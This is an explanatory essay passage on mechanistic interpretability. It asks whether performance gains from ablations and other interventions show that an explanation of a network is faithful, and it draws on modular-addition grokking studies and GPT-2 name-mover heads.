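# Performance gains from interventions as evidence for mechanistic explanations

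## Why a performance gain is taken as evidence for an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of weights (the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs), and nobody writes down the method that the finished network follows. Researchers try to recover that method by examining the network's internals. The result is a mechanistic explanation, a claim about which components carry out a behaviour and what each one computes. A component is any part that a researcher can single out, such as an attention head, a neuron, a weight matrix, a direction in the space of internal values, or a feature (an internal pattern that represents a concept).

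Researchers have no answer key for checking explanations of how a network works. One popular check is to change the components that an explanation identifies and run the task again. If the network does better, researchers take the gain as evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network really does. The plainest example is *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues replaced parts of a small network trained on modular addition with the formulas in their explanation and counted the occasional improvement as evidence for it.

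Critics accept that performance improved but question whether this supports the explanation. A change to a network can help for reasons unrelated to the explanation, in which case the components it identifies may only be correlated with the behaviour. This matters most where people want to rely on the explanation for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists uses of mechanistic analysis that include detecting intentions hidden by a model's outputs and providing guarantees that hold beyond the inputs already tested. Both uses need an explanation that is true of the network as it runs, and a good score from a modified network can't replace one.

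### The parts of a transformer

Most work in the field concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and carries one such vector per position through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice:

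stream after a layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores how well the other available positions match it, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and combines information from those positions in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to map the results back into the stream. Each of the intermediate numbers belongs to one neuron. The activation of a neuron or head is its value on a particular input, so activations vary from prompt to prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

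Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final stream is the sum of the initial token vector and all the layers' contributions, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. A researcher can therefore subtract one head's contribution and keep the rest of the sum. But later components will then receive different inputs, so their contributions may change.

At the end, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. Researchers measure performance in several ways. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus that of a specified wrong answer. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct token, so lower is better. One measure can improve while another stays the same. With two candidate answers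 and a logit difference of 2, the correct answer gets a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. Doubling every logit leaves the network's answer unchanged but raises the probability to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.02.

### Ways to intervene

In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes a component's activations or weights and measures the output again. The most common kind is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation with its activation on some other prompt.

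The choice of ablation method affects results. A component may never output zero in ordinary use, so setting it to zero can give the rest of the network inputs unlike those it normally gets. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They studied circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. They compared pairs of equally large circuits on a task in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. They ablated everything outside each circuit and scored the circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. The score favoured the circuit that less often completed the span with a later year in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. Their measure of answer quality also used resampling, which tilts the comparison somewhat,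 but the candidate circuits were the same both times.

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the network into another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the researcher runs the network on a corrupted version of a prompt and replaces chosen activations with those from a run on the clean prompt. If the network then gives the right answer, the patched activations were enough to restore it.

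A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to activations to push the output in a chosen direction. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) writes the edited activation as o + αθ, where o is the original activation, θ is the vector and α is the strength of the push. One way to compute θ is to take the average activation on examples of one kind, such as true answers, and subtract the average on examples of the opposite kind. Weight edits change the network itself instead of one run of it. With them, an engineer can insert, remove or correct a behaviour without retraining the whole model.

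### Faithful and merely correlated explanations

A faithful explanation describes the computation that the unmodified network uses. An explanation is merely correlated when the components it describes vary with the behaviour, or let researchers change it, but do not perform the function the explanation attributes to them.

Suppose a small network classifies film reviews as positive or negative. A researcher notices that neuron N is active on most positive reviews and proposes that N detects words of praise and raises the score for "positive". This explanation could be true. But N could instead respond to exclamation marks and have only a weak connection to the score for "positive", with other neurons determining the classification. N's activity would still closely track praise, because enthusiastic reviewers use many exclamation marks.

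The researcher tests the second network on 100 reviews, half of them positive. Unmodified, it classifies all 50 negative reviews correctly but misses 10 of the positive ones, so its accuracy is 90% and its errors all lean towards "negative". The researcher then adds a large constant to N's activation, which pushes every review towards "positive" through the faint connection. The network now classifies seven of the ten missed reviews correctly and gets two negative reviews wrong, raising accuracy to 95%. Changing N caused this gain, but the gain has nothing to do with praise. The same method would have worked with any neuron that had some connection to that score.

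Stricter tests distinguish the two networks. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. N is not necessary in the second network, because removing it would change almost no verdicts. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask that an intervention on the identified components produce the predicted change and leave unrelated behaviour intact. In the second network, the intervention pushes the verdict on every review, whatever its wording, which the praise theory does not predict.

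### The argument and its best case

Set out in steps, the inference from gain to explanation runs as follows.

1. According to the explanation, component C does X, and X helps with the task.
2. If that is right, strengthening C, or removing whatever interferes with it, should improve performance.
3. Researchers make the change, and performance improves.
4. So the explanation is probably faithful.

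When an explanation predicts that an intervention will improve performance, and it does, the explanation deserves more belief than it had. Scientists reason this way all the time. People who use this argument don't mean it as a deduction, which would be a fallacy because it would go from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A".

Such a prediction deserves weight because observation alone is a poor guide to what a network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Some of its activations still correlated with the sentiment of film reviews, at least before any correction for testing many correlations at once, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the sentiment better than chance. Patterns in activations are therefore easy to find even where there is no mechanism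 behind them. An intervention is a stricter test. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that if ablating, or removing, an attention head lowers performance, that head must have been contributing causally.

A gain looks even more impressive because most arbitrary changes to a network hurt its performance or do nothing. Training has already adjusted the weights for low loss, so a change made without insight is unlikely to improve performance. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), ablating 11 random neurons left the probability of the model's predicted word at about 99.8% of its former value. The essay *downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues that an illusory insight should not be able to "move the needle on a practical task". It also requires the result to beat the best method that doesn't use interpretability. Orgad and colleagues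 likewise regard practical results as evidence that an insight is about the model rather than an artefact of the analysis.

The argument still has two weaknesses. First, a component can causally affect performance even if the explanation of its role is false. In the example, neuron N affected the verdict, but the theory about praise was wrong. Second, the rule that arbitrary damage hurts performance has exceptions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that in large pretrained models, many random changes to the weights improve performance on a particular task while tending to degrade others, and that such changes become more common as models grow. The rule may hold for a model's abilities taken together but be unreliable for a single score, which is what researchers usually report when they claim a gain.

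### The objection as a likelihood ratio

Bayes's theorem shows how much a gain should move opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(gain if faithful) / P(gain if not faithful)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A researcher who thinks the explanation is as likely to be faithful as not has prior odds of 1. If faithful explanations of this sort yield a gain 80% of the time and unfaithful ones do so 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and the probability that the explanation is faithful rises from 50% to about 62%. If unfaithful ones yield a gain only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, and the probability rises to about 94%. A sceptic who started at 20% would end at about 29% in the first case and 80% in the second.

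The ratio depends mostly on its denominator, the probability of a gain if the explanation is wrong. If that probability is 0.5, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if a faithful explanation were certain to yield a gain, and a gain can raise the probability that the explanation is right from 50% to at most 67%. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes the same point about science in general and concludes that researchers should measure how often a convincing result appears when the claim is false. The size of the gain matters only through its effect on this ratio. An improvement of 20 points is better evidence than one of 2 points only if wrong explanations produce it less often.

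Researchers usually estimate the bottom figure with a matched random control. They apply the same kind and size of intervention to randomly chosen components and count how often performance improves as much. Barez and colleagues build this comparison into their tests of necessity and sufficiency, and statistical tests can attach an error range to the count. But a random control covers only one way the explanation could be wrong. The researcher picked neuron N because it tracked the right answer, and intervening on components picked that way may improve performance more often than intervening on random ones, even if the explanation is false. A random control can therefore make the bottom figure look smaller than it is.

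Trying many variants of an intervention raises the chance of finding a gain even if none of them is faithful to the explanation. Suppose each unfaithful variant has a 5% chance of producing a gain. A researcher who tries 20 independent variants and reports the best will find a gain with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the gain loses most of its value as evidence. Random search illustrates how misleading the best of many tries can be. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test of 300 random changes to a model's weights on school mathematics problems. The researchers kept the 20 changes that scored highest on one set of problems and tried them on a fresh set. On average, only about a fifth of the 20 still improved the model.

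### What a gain leaves unexplained

There is something odd about offering an improvement as proof of faithfulness. An explanation of the unmodified network ought to account for the performance of that network, mistakes included. The standard measure for circuits reflects this. As *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it,

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

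The ideal value is 1. A circuit that outperforms the full model scores above 1, so it misses the target just as one that underperforms does. *Sparse Transformer* notes that a circuit can outperform the full model when the neurons left out of it were, on balance, suppressing the answer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has a similar criterion, under which researchers should be able to ablate any combination of the unimportant components without changing the output, so an ablation that improves the output also fails.

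In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared circuits' answers with those of the full model, GPT-2 small. Their main task is to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The circuits they tested under mean ablation agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so whenever a circuit disagreed with a wrong answer, it gave the right one. The model errs on fewer than 1% of these prompts, so the low agreement on its mistakes barely changes an average score.

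Restoring 63 of the omitted attention heads to one published circuit, each at a specific position in the sentence, raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Random additions with matching structure reached at most 41.3%. The explanation had left out much of what produced the errors.

A defender can answer that the explanation only covered how the network gets answers right, and that something else in the network was interfering. That may well be true, but it narrows the claim. The claim that C does X can still hold, but the claim that this is how the network does the task cannot, because the unmodified network does the task with the interference present. How much this matters depends on what the explanation left out, which could be faint noise or a competing mechanism.

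### Rival causes of a gain

A rival cause is any effect of an intervention, other than the one the explanation describes, that could produce the same gain. Seven of them recur in the literature on interventions:

- Noise removal: the intervention deletes variation that blurred the scores, whatever computation produced the signal underneath.
- Rescaled confidence: the logits grow or shrink together, so the loss improves while the answers stay the same.
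- Removal of a competitor: the ablated component was favouring a wrong answer, and the right one now wins by default.
- Information added by the intervention: a patched activation or a fitted vector brings in something about the answer that the network had not computed.
- Extra computation: the modified network performs more processing steps on the problem than the original did.
- Selection of the best of many tries: the researcher tested many components, layers or strengths and reported the one that happened to score highest.
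- Compensation by other components: parts of the network outside the explanation respond to the change and produce the improvement credited to C.

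## Modular addition and the removal of unused frequencies

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. Interpretability researchers like it because the right answer is easy to compute for every input and a very small network can learn the task. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network receives three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer c. It has four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

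The team trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network memorised its training pairs early but began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking. The finished network answers almost every test pair correctly, with a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷. Its accuracy has almost no room to improve, so the gains discussed here are reductions in an already tiny loss.

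### The algorithm attributed to the network

On this account the network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation.

1. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. It does the same for b. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and it sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. The network uses five key frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
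2. The attention heads and the MLP turn these into waves in a + b, following two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights form cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The five frequencies add up, each with its own strength αₖ:

logit(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

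Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency would not be enough to separate the right answer clearly, because some wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at k = 35, so its total over the two frequencies is 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer.

Much of the evidence for this account comes from the weights and activations. The embedding matrix has appreciable size at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of those. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five key frequencies, make up nearly all of the matrix that maps neurons to logits, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along these directions, the neurons' activations are close to multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which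 explain 93–98% of the variance. The formula in step 4, with five fitted strengths, explains 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million logits.

### The interventions

Nanda and colleagues tested this account with both replacements and deletions, and in several cases the loss fell.

Losses this small are easier to compare as margins. If the right answer's logit exceeds each of the 112 wrong ones by the same margin m, the loss is ln(1 + 112e⁻ᵐ), which is about 112e⁻ᵐ for large m. A loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ therefore corresponds to a margin of about 20. The last column of the table converts the team's reported losses in this way.

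| Intervention | Loss afterwards | Equivalent change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas in one frequency each | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.03 |
| Restrict neurons to waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ (77% lower) | +1.5 |
| Delete all but 40 of the 12,769 Fourier components of the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ (70% lower) | +1.2 |
| Project neuron activations onto the ten predicted directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ (50% lower) | +0.7 |
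| Remove the ten predicted directions | 5.27 | −20.5 |
| Remove the direct path around the MLP | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.3 |

The Fourier components in the third row come from treating each logit as a 113 × 113 table, with one entry per pair of inputs, and rewriting the table as a sum of waves. Eight components are kept for each key frequency, 40 in total.

The 70% fall in loss amounts to a gain of only 1.2 logits on a margin of 20. Multiplying every logit by 1.06 would produce the same fall without changing a single answer, and that would not be evidence that the model uses trigonometry. Removing the direct path around the MLP nearly quadrupled the loss, which amounts to 1.3 logits, and the team treated this damage as small enough to ignore because the baseline loss was so low. By that standard, a gain of 1.2 logits can't count for much by its size alone.

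Removing the ten directions has a much larger effect, raising the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss substantially, while deleting any other single frequency did no harm. In four more networks trained from different random starts, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else cut it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The harm from removing the key frequencies is much stronger evidence than the gains from removing everything else that the network depends on those frequencies.

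In the first two rows of the table, the fitted formulas raise the loss by only 3%, even though they include terms that the idealised algorithm doesn't need. Removing those terms lowers the loss by 77%. The 3% rise is better evidence that the researchers described the neurons correctly, because the loss stays close to the original. The 77% drop shows that the real neurons carry something more than waves in a + b, and that this slightly worsens the network's performance.

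### Noise and lookup tables

The neurons and logits might carry noise. If the logits contain random error spread evenly over the 12,769 Fourier components, keeping only 40 of them retains 0.3% of the error's variance and reduces its typical size by a factor of √(12,769/40), or about 18. The error shrinks by this much whatever computation produced the signal, and the signal is preserved if it lies within the 40 components.

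The error would not have to be large to account for the whole 70% drop in loss. If it makes the margin vary from pair to pair with standard deviation s, the average loss rises by a factor of e to the power s²/2, because pairs with lowered margins add more loss than pairs with raised margins remove. With s = 1.55 the factor is 3.3, so removing the error would cut the loss by 70%. An error of that size is possible, since the five-cosine formula leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained.

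The gain does count against some rival explanations. A network might store the answers as a lookup table, giving the right answer a logit of 20 and every wrong answer 0. Written as waves, such a spike contains all 56 frequencies in equal amounts:

spike = (20/113) × (1 + 2 Σ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)))

Keeping only five of the 56 frequencies leaves a peak 10/113 as high, or about 1.8. The right answer would still rank first, but the loss would rise to about 3. A lookup table with little noise should therefore do far worse under the filter, but the actual network did slightly better. This argument doesn't rule out a much taller spike with heavy noise. The five-cosine formula would fit the logits of such a spike badly, though, because even a clean spike has only 5/56 of its variance, or 9%, at the key frequencies, compared with the measured 95%.

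### Averaging over pairs with the same sum

The 77% gain may also come from averaging across inputs. To restrict a neuron to waves in a + b, the researchers need its activation on every input. Each sum modulo 113 arises from 113 different pairs, and the restriction in effect replaces the neuron's activation on each pair with a smoothed average over all 113. The modified network therefore uses activations from many runs to produce each answer, instead of from a single run as in the original.

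Averaging of this kind lowers the loss almost by construction. If two pairs with the same sum have margins of 18 and 22, giving both a margin of 20 leaves the average margin unchanged and cuts their average loss by 73%. Loss is a convex function of the logits, meaning that it curves upwards, so averaging lowers the loss on low-margin pairs by more than it raises the loss on high-margin pairs. For any network, replacing the logits on each pair with their average over every pair with the same sum cannot raise the average loss across the full set of pairs. The other half of the intervention, which discards all but five frequencies, could have raised the loss, so the gain is evidence that five are enough.

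Projecting activations onto the ten directions is a cleaner test because it uses only activations from the run being tested. It also gave the smallest of the three gains.

An intervention can also improve performance by isolating a real mechanism that does not yet determine what the network does. Nanda and colleagues applied a similar filter, which keeps only a constant and the key-frequency waves in a + b, to the network during training. From roughly the 1,400th to the 9,400th pass, the loss on test pairs stayed flat and high while the filtered loss began to fall. The filter improved performance because the Fourier mechanism was already forming, although a memorised solution still controlled the output. The researchers used this result to show that grokking is gradual, and it is good evidence for that. But the Fourier algorithm would have been the wrong description of how the network answered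 test pairs at that time, since the network was getting them wrong.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Even in a finished network, the same frequencies can serve a different computation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and they described these as using the algorithm above, which they named the Clock. Others had constant attention, so that every head weighted all positions equally whatever the input. In these they found a procedure they called the Pizza. For one frequency, the two give these logits:

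Clock: logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both begin by placing a and b on a circle. The Clock multiplies their coordinates to obtain the angle of a + b. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle, and finds which "slice" it falls in. This needs only an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The Pizza is weak when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet, and the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is close to zero. Using several circles helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

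The Fourier filter would improve a network that followed the Pizza formula. The factor in front depends on a − b and averages 2/π, or about 0.64. Its variation around that average produces waves at other frequencies, such as double the original one. None of the doubled frequencies is among the five key frequencies in the network that adds modulo 113, so a filter built for those five would delete them and leave

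0.64 × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock formula at a reduced height. Strong pairs lose margin and weak pairs gain it, so the average loss falls by the convexity argument. The filter would therefore produce a gain in a network that doesn't use the Clock and make its logits look as though it did. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is close to 1, so the gain gives no reason to prefer either.

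Zhong and colleagues devised tests that either measure the dependence on a − b that the filter removes or examine the inputs. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The two responses are identical in a network that only adds the embeddings, but differ in one that multiplies them, because the response to a then depends on the value of b. Their Pizza example scored 99.4% and their Clock example 33.4%. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza and 0.85 for the Clock.

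They also cut the embeddings down to a single circle at a time. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the Clock network's accuracy did not vary with a − b. It is hard to see how noise removal or a change of scale could produce failures that the formula predicted in advance and in detail. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

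A good fit to the complete logits is much weaker evidence, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied networks with constant attention, which should use the Pizza. Yet the Clock formula fitted the logits of their main example better than the Pizza formula, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The cause was a small secondary wave in each neuron at twice its main frequency. This wave adds to the right answer's logit when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza's contribution is weak, so the total resembles a Clock's. When the researchers isolated the part of the logits that comes from the absolute value, the Pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85. The 95% fit in the original study therefore doesn't prove that the network used the Clock, because a network built on the Pizza can match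 the Clock formula at least as closely.

### Later accounts

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as two algorithms or one depends partly on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a description general enough to include both. It is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under smaller divisors. For example, the only non-negative whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller divisors, but a neuron tuned to one frequency can still respond to a band of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Bands from several frequencies overlap most at the right answer. The number of frequencies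 needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed that pattern.

Under the proposal, networks can implement this template with different circuits, such as the Clock and the Pizza. The performance gain from deleting unused frequencies is as consistent with this proposal as with the original account. The gain is therefore reasonable evidence for the template but poor evidence for any particular circuit.

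Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the Clock does not occur in practice. They took the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks these inputs formed a flat, filled disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. Adding pairs of points on a circle produces such a disc, whereas a Clock in which attention had already computed the angle of a + b would produce only the rim. They also compared 703 networks trained with ordinary attention and 703 trained with constant attention, and found very similar distributions of the inputs to which neurons responded most.

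Results in their appendix complicate the conclusion. They recomputed gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, and compared the two kinds of network by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions match. The discrepancy was 0.775, which they label a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance it was smaller, at 0.208, and neither measure sorted every network correctly. The two architectures seem to share a geometry at the neurons' inputs but differ in how they respond to a and b. Calling them the same algorithm is defensible, but it leaves out a difference that matters for predicting the effect of changing one input.

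The disagreement concerns step 2 of the original explanation, where the network multiplies waves in a by waves in b. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs with formulas that contain such products. McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs to first-layer neurons and found that a plain sum, one wave in a plus one wave in b, was usually enough. Both can be right, because applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates product terms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes a network built on this principle. Each neuron computes ReLU(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)) with random phases φ₁ and φ₂, and its output is added to the score for answer c with weight cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). The paper states that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as neurons are added. Averaged over the random phases, each neuron's contribution is a positive multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock formula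 appears at the output although no separate part of the network multiplies anything.

None of the ablation gains could have revealed this, because they concern which frequencies matter and what form the output takes, and they would be the same wherever the multiplication happened. Yip and colleagues similarly object that the original study described what enters and leaves the MLP but treated the MLP as a black box. In constant-attention networks, they found that the sum over neurons behaves like a numerical approximation to an integral, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle under a curve. The exact integral is a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)), and in their main example the approximation was within 3–5% of it.

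The circles have held up better than any account of the computation between them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular organisation a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but by a strict criterion Zhong and colleagues classed only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers as circular. The rest arranged their embeddings along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of those unexplained.

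### Controls for this case

The simplest control for the size of the gain is to multiply the logits of the unmodified and filtered networks by whatever constant gives each the lowest loss, then compare the two. Any remaining advantage cannot come from overall confidence. To control for averaging, the same experiment could use only interventions that work on one run at a time, such as the projection onto ten directions.

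A matched random control would keep five frequencies chosen at random. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, ran a close equivalent on networks without attention that add modulo 31. They ranked the 15 possible frequencies by their strength in the input weights. Accuracy was 86% when they kept only the top six and 40% when they kept six random ones. It was 19% when they removed the top six and 62% when they removed six random ones. All of these interventions lowered accuracy, but the differences between them are still clear evidence that the leading frequencies carry the computation.

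Random frequencies can't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, because both need the same frequencies. The usual measure of fit doesn't help much either. Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either formula could explain 81% of the variance in logits made by the other. They therefore used two other tests. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.97 in every network they checked, and adding Pizza terms hardly improved the fit, so they concluded that none of their networks computed the Pizza. But their networks receive a and b side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found high distance irrelevance in networks of that type whose first-layer neurons only add waves, so a Clock-like output does not guarantee that a network performs the Clock's intermediate steps.

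The most direct control is to run the intervention on a network for which the explanation is known to be false. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, for a related task in which a network learns the result of applying two reorderings of five objects in sequence. Stander and colleagues had explained such networks by how their neurons treat whole families of reorderings alike, and had used interventions as evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not work that way and got results in the same direction. In Bayesian terms, they estimated that the probability of the evidence under a wrong explanation was not low.

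They also tried a test that is harder for an approximate explanation to pass. A program uses the explanation to construct an idealised network, measures how far the real weights could depart from it, and uses this to compute a minimum accuracy that the real network is certain to reach. The program must run faster than trying every input, so it has to rely on the explanation. For the earlier explanation, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% in all 100 networks they trained. For their own, it was at least 95% in 45 of them, and computing it took about a third as long as checking every input. A poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a better proof from the same explanation might give a higher one. But in many of the networks where their own guarantee failed, the researchers looked inside and found that the weights did depart from their account, whereas a higher score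 after an intervention would have given them no reason to look.

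## Attention heads whose removal helps a model pick the right name

In modular addition, the interventions slightly reduced a loss that was already close to zero. Interventions on language models can produce much larger gains. On a simple naming task, removing two of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, makes the odds of the right name over the wrong one almost ten times as high. This gain does not show that the two heads are harmful, because at least one of them helps the model predict ordinary text, and most of the gain disappears if researchers first remove the heads that supply the right name.

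Zhang and colleagues used the same task to compare circuits. The model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A model can solve it by choosing the name that appears only once. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 of these sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Accuracy has little room to improve, so a gain on this task mostly means a wider margin on answers that were already right.

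### Name movers, negative name movers and backups

Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that John appears twice, and others use that information to turn attention away from both mentions of John. In the last step, three name mover heads attend from the end of the sentence mostly to Mary and raise the logit of her name. These three heads are 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

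Wang and colleagues found these heads with a form of activation patching that changes only a head's direct contribution to the logits. They replaced that contribution with the one the head makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names and so has no right answer. Patching the name movers sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, sharply raised it. The team called these two heads the negative name movers because they attend to the same names but lower those names' logits.

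A separate test supports both labels without relying on changes in performance. The researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a single name. The name movers promoted that name among their top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers reversed the sign of the negative name movers' output, those heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. These results make it fairly certain what the five heads write, but it is harder to say what removing them reveals about how the model does the task.

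Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads supplied the right name instead. The team picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and named them backup name movers. Before the removal, four had already resembled name movers, while the rest had behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

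In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of this work with new software. They found that the same three heads had the strongest positive influence on the answer and the same two had the strongest negative influence. But when they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages, the logit difference improved slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. If a gain from removal were a sign of harm, the name movers would be working slightly against the right answer, which contradicts every direct measurement of what they write. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude only that the result doesn't show these heads to be necessary.

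Gains of this kind occur on more than one task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes running on ordinary text. Later components often made up for part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair. The amount of repair varied a great deal between prompts, and on some it exceeded the removed head's contribution, so removing a useful head can leave a model with a higher score than before.

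### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model to hedge, since a confident mistake is costly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, investigated this by studying head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They found that it performs a general operation in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the network predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love".
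2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including the correct one, "war".

On the naming task, the same three steps lower the score of the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends to the earlier mention and lowers the logit for "Mary". The head suppresses "Mary" in the same way it suppresses "love", and has no special role in getting names wrong. It lowers the right answer's score here because the test uses sentences in which the repeated word is correct.

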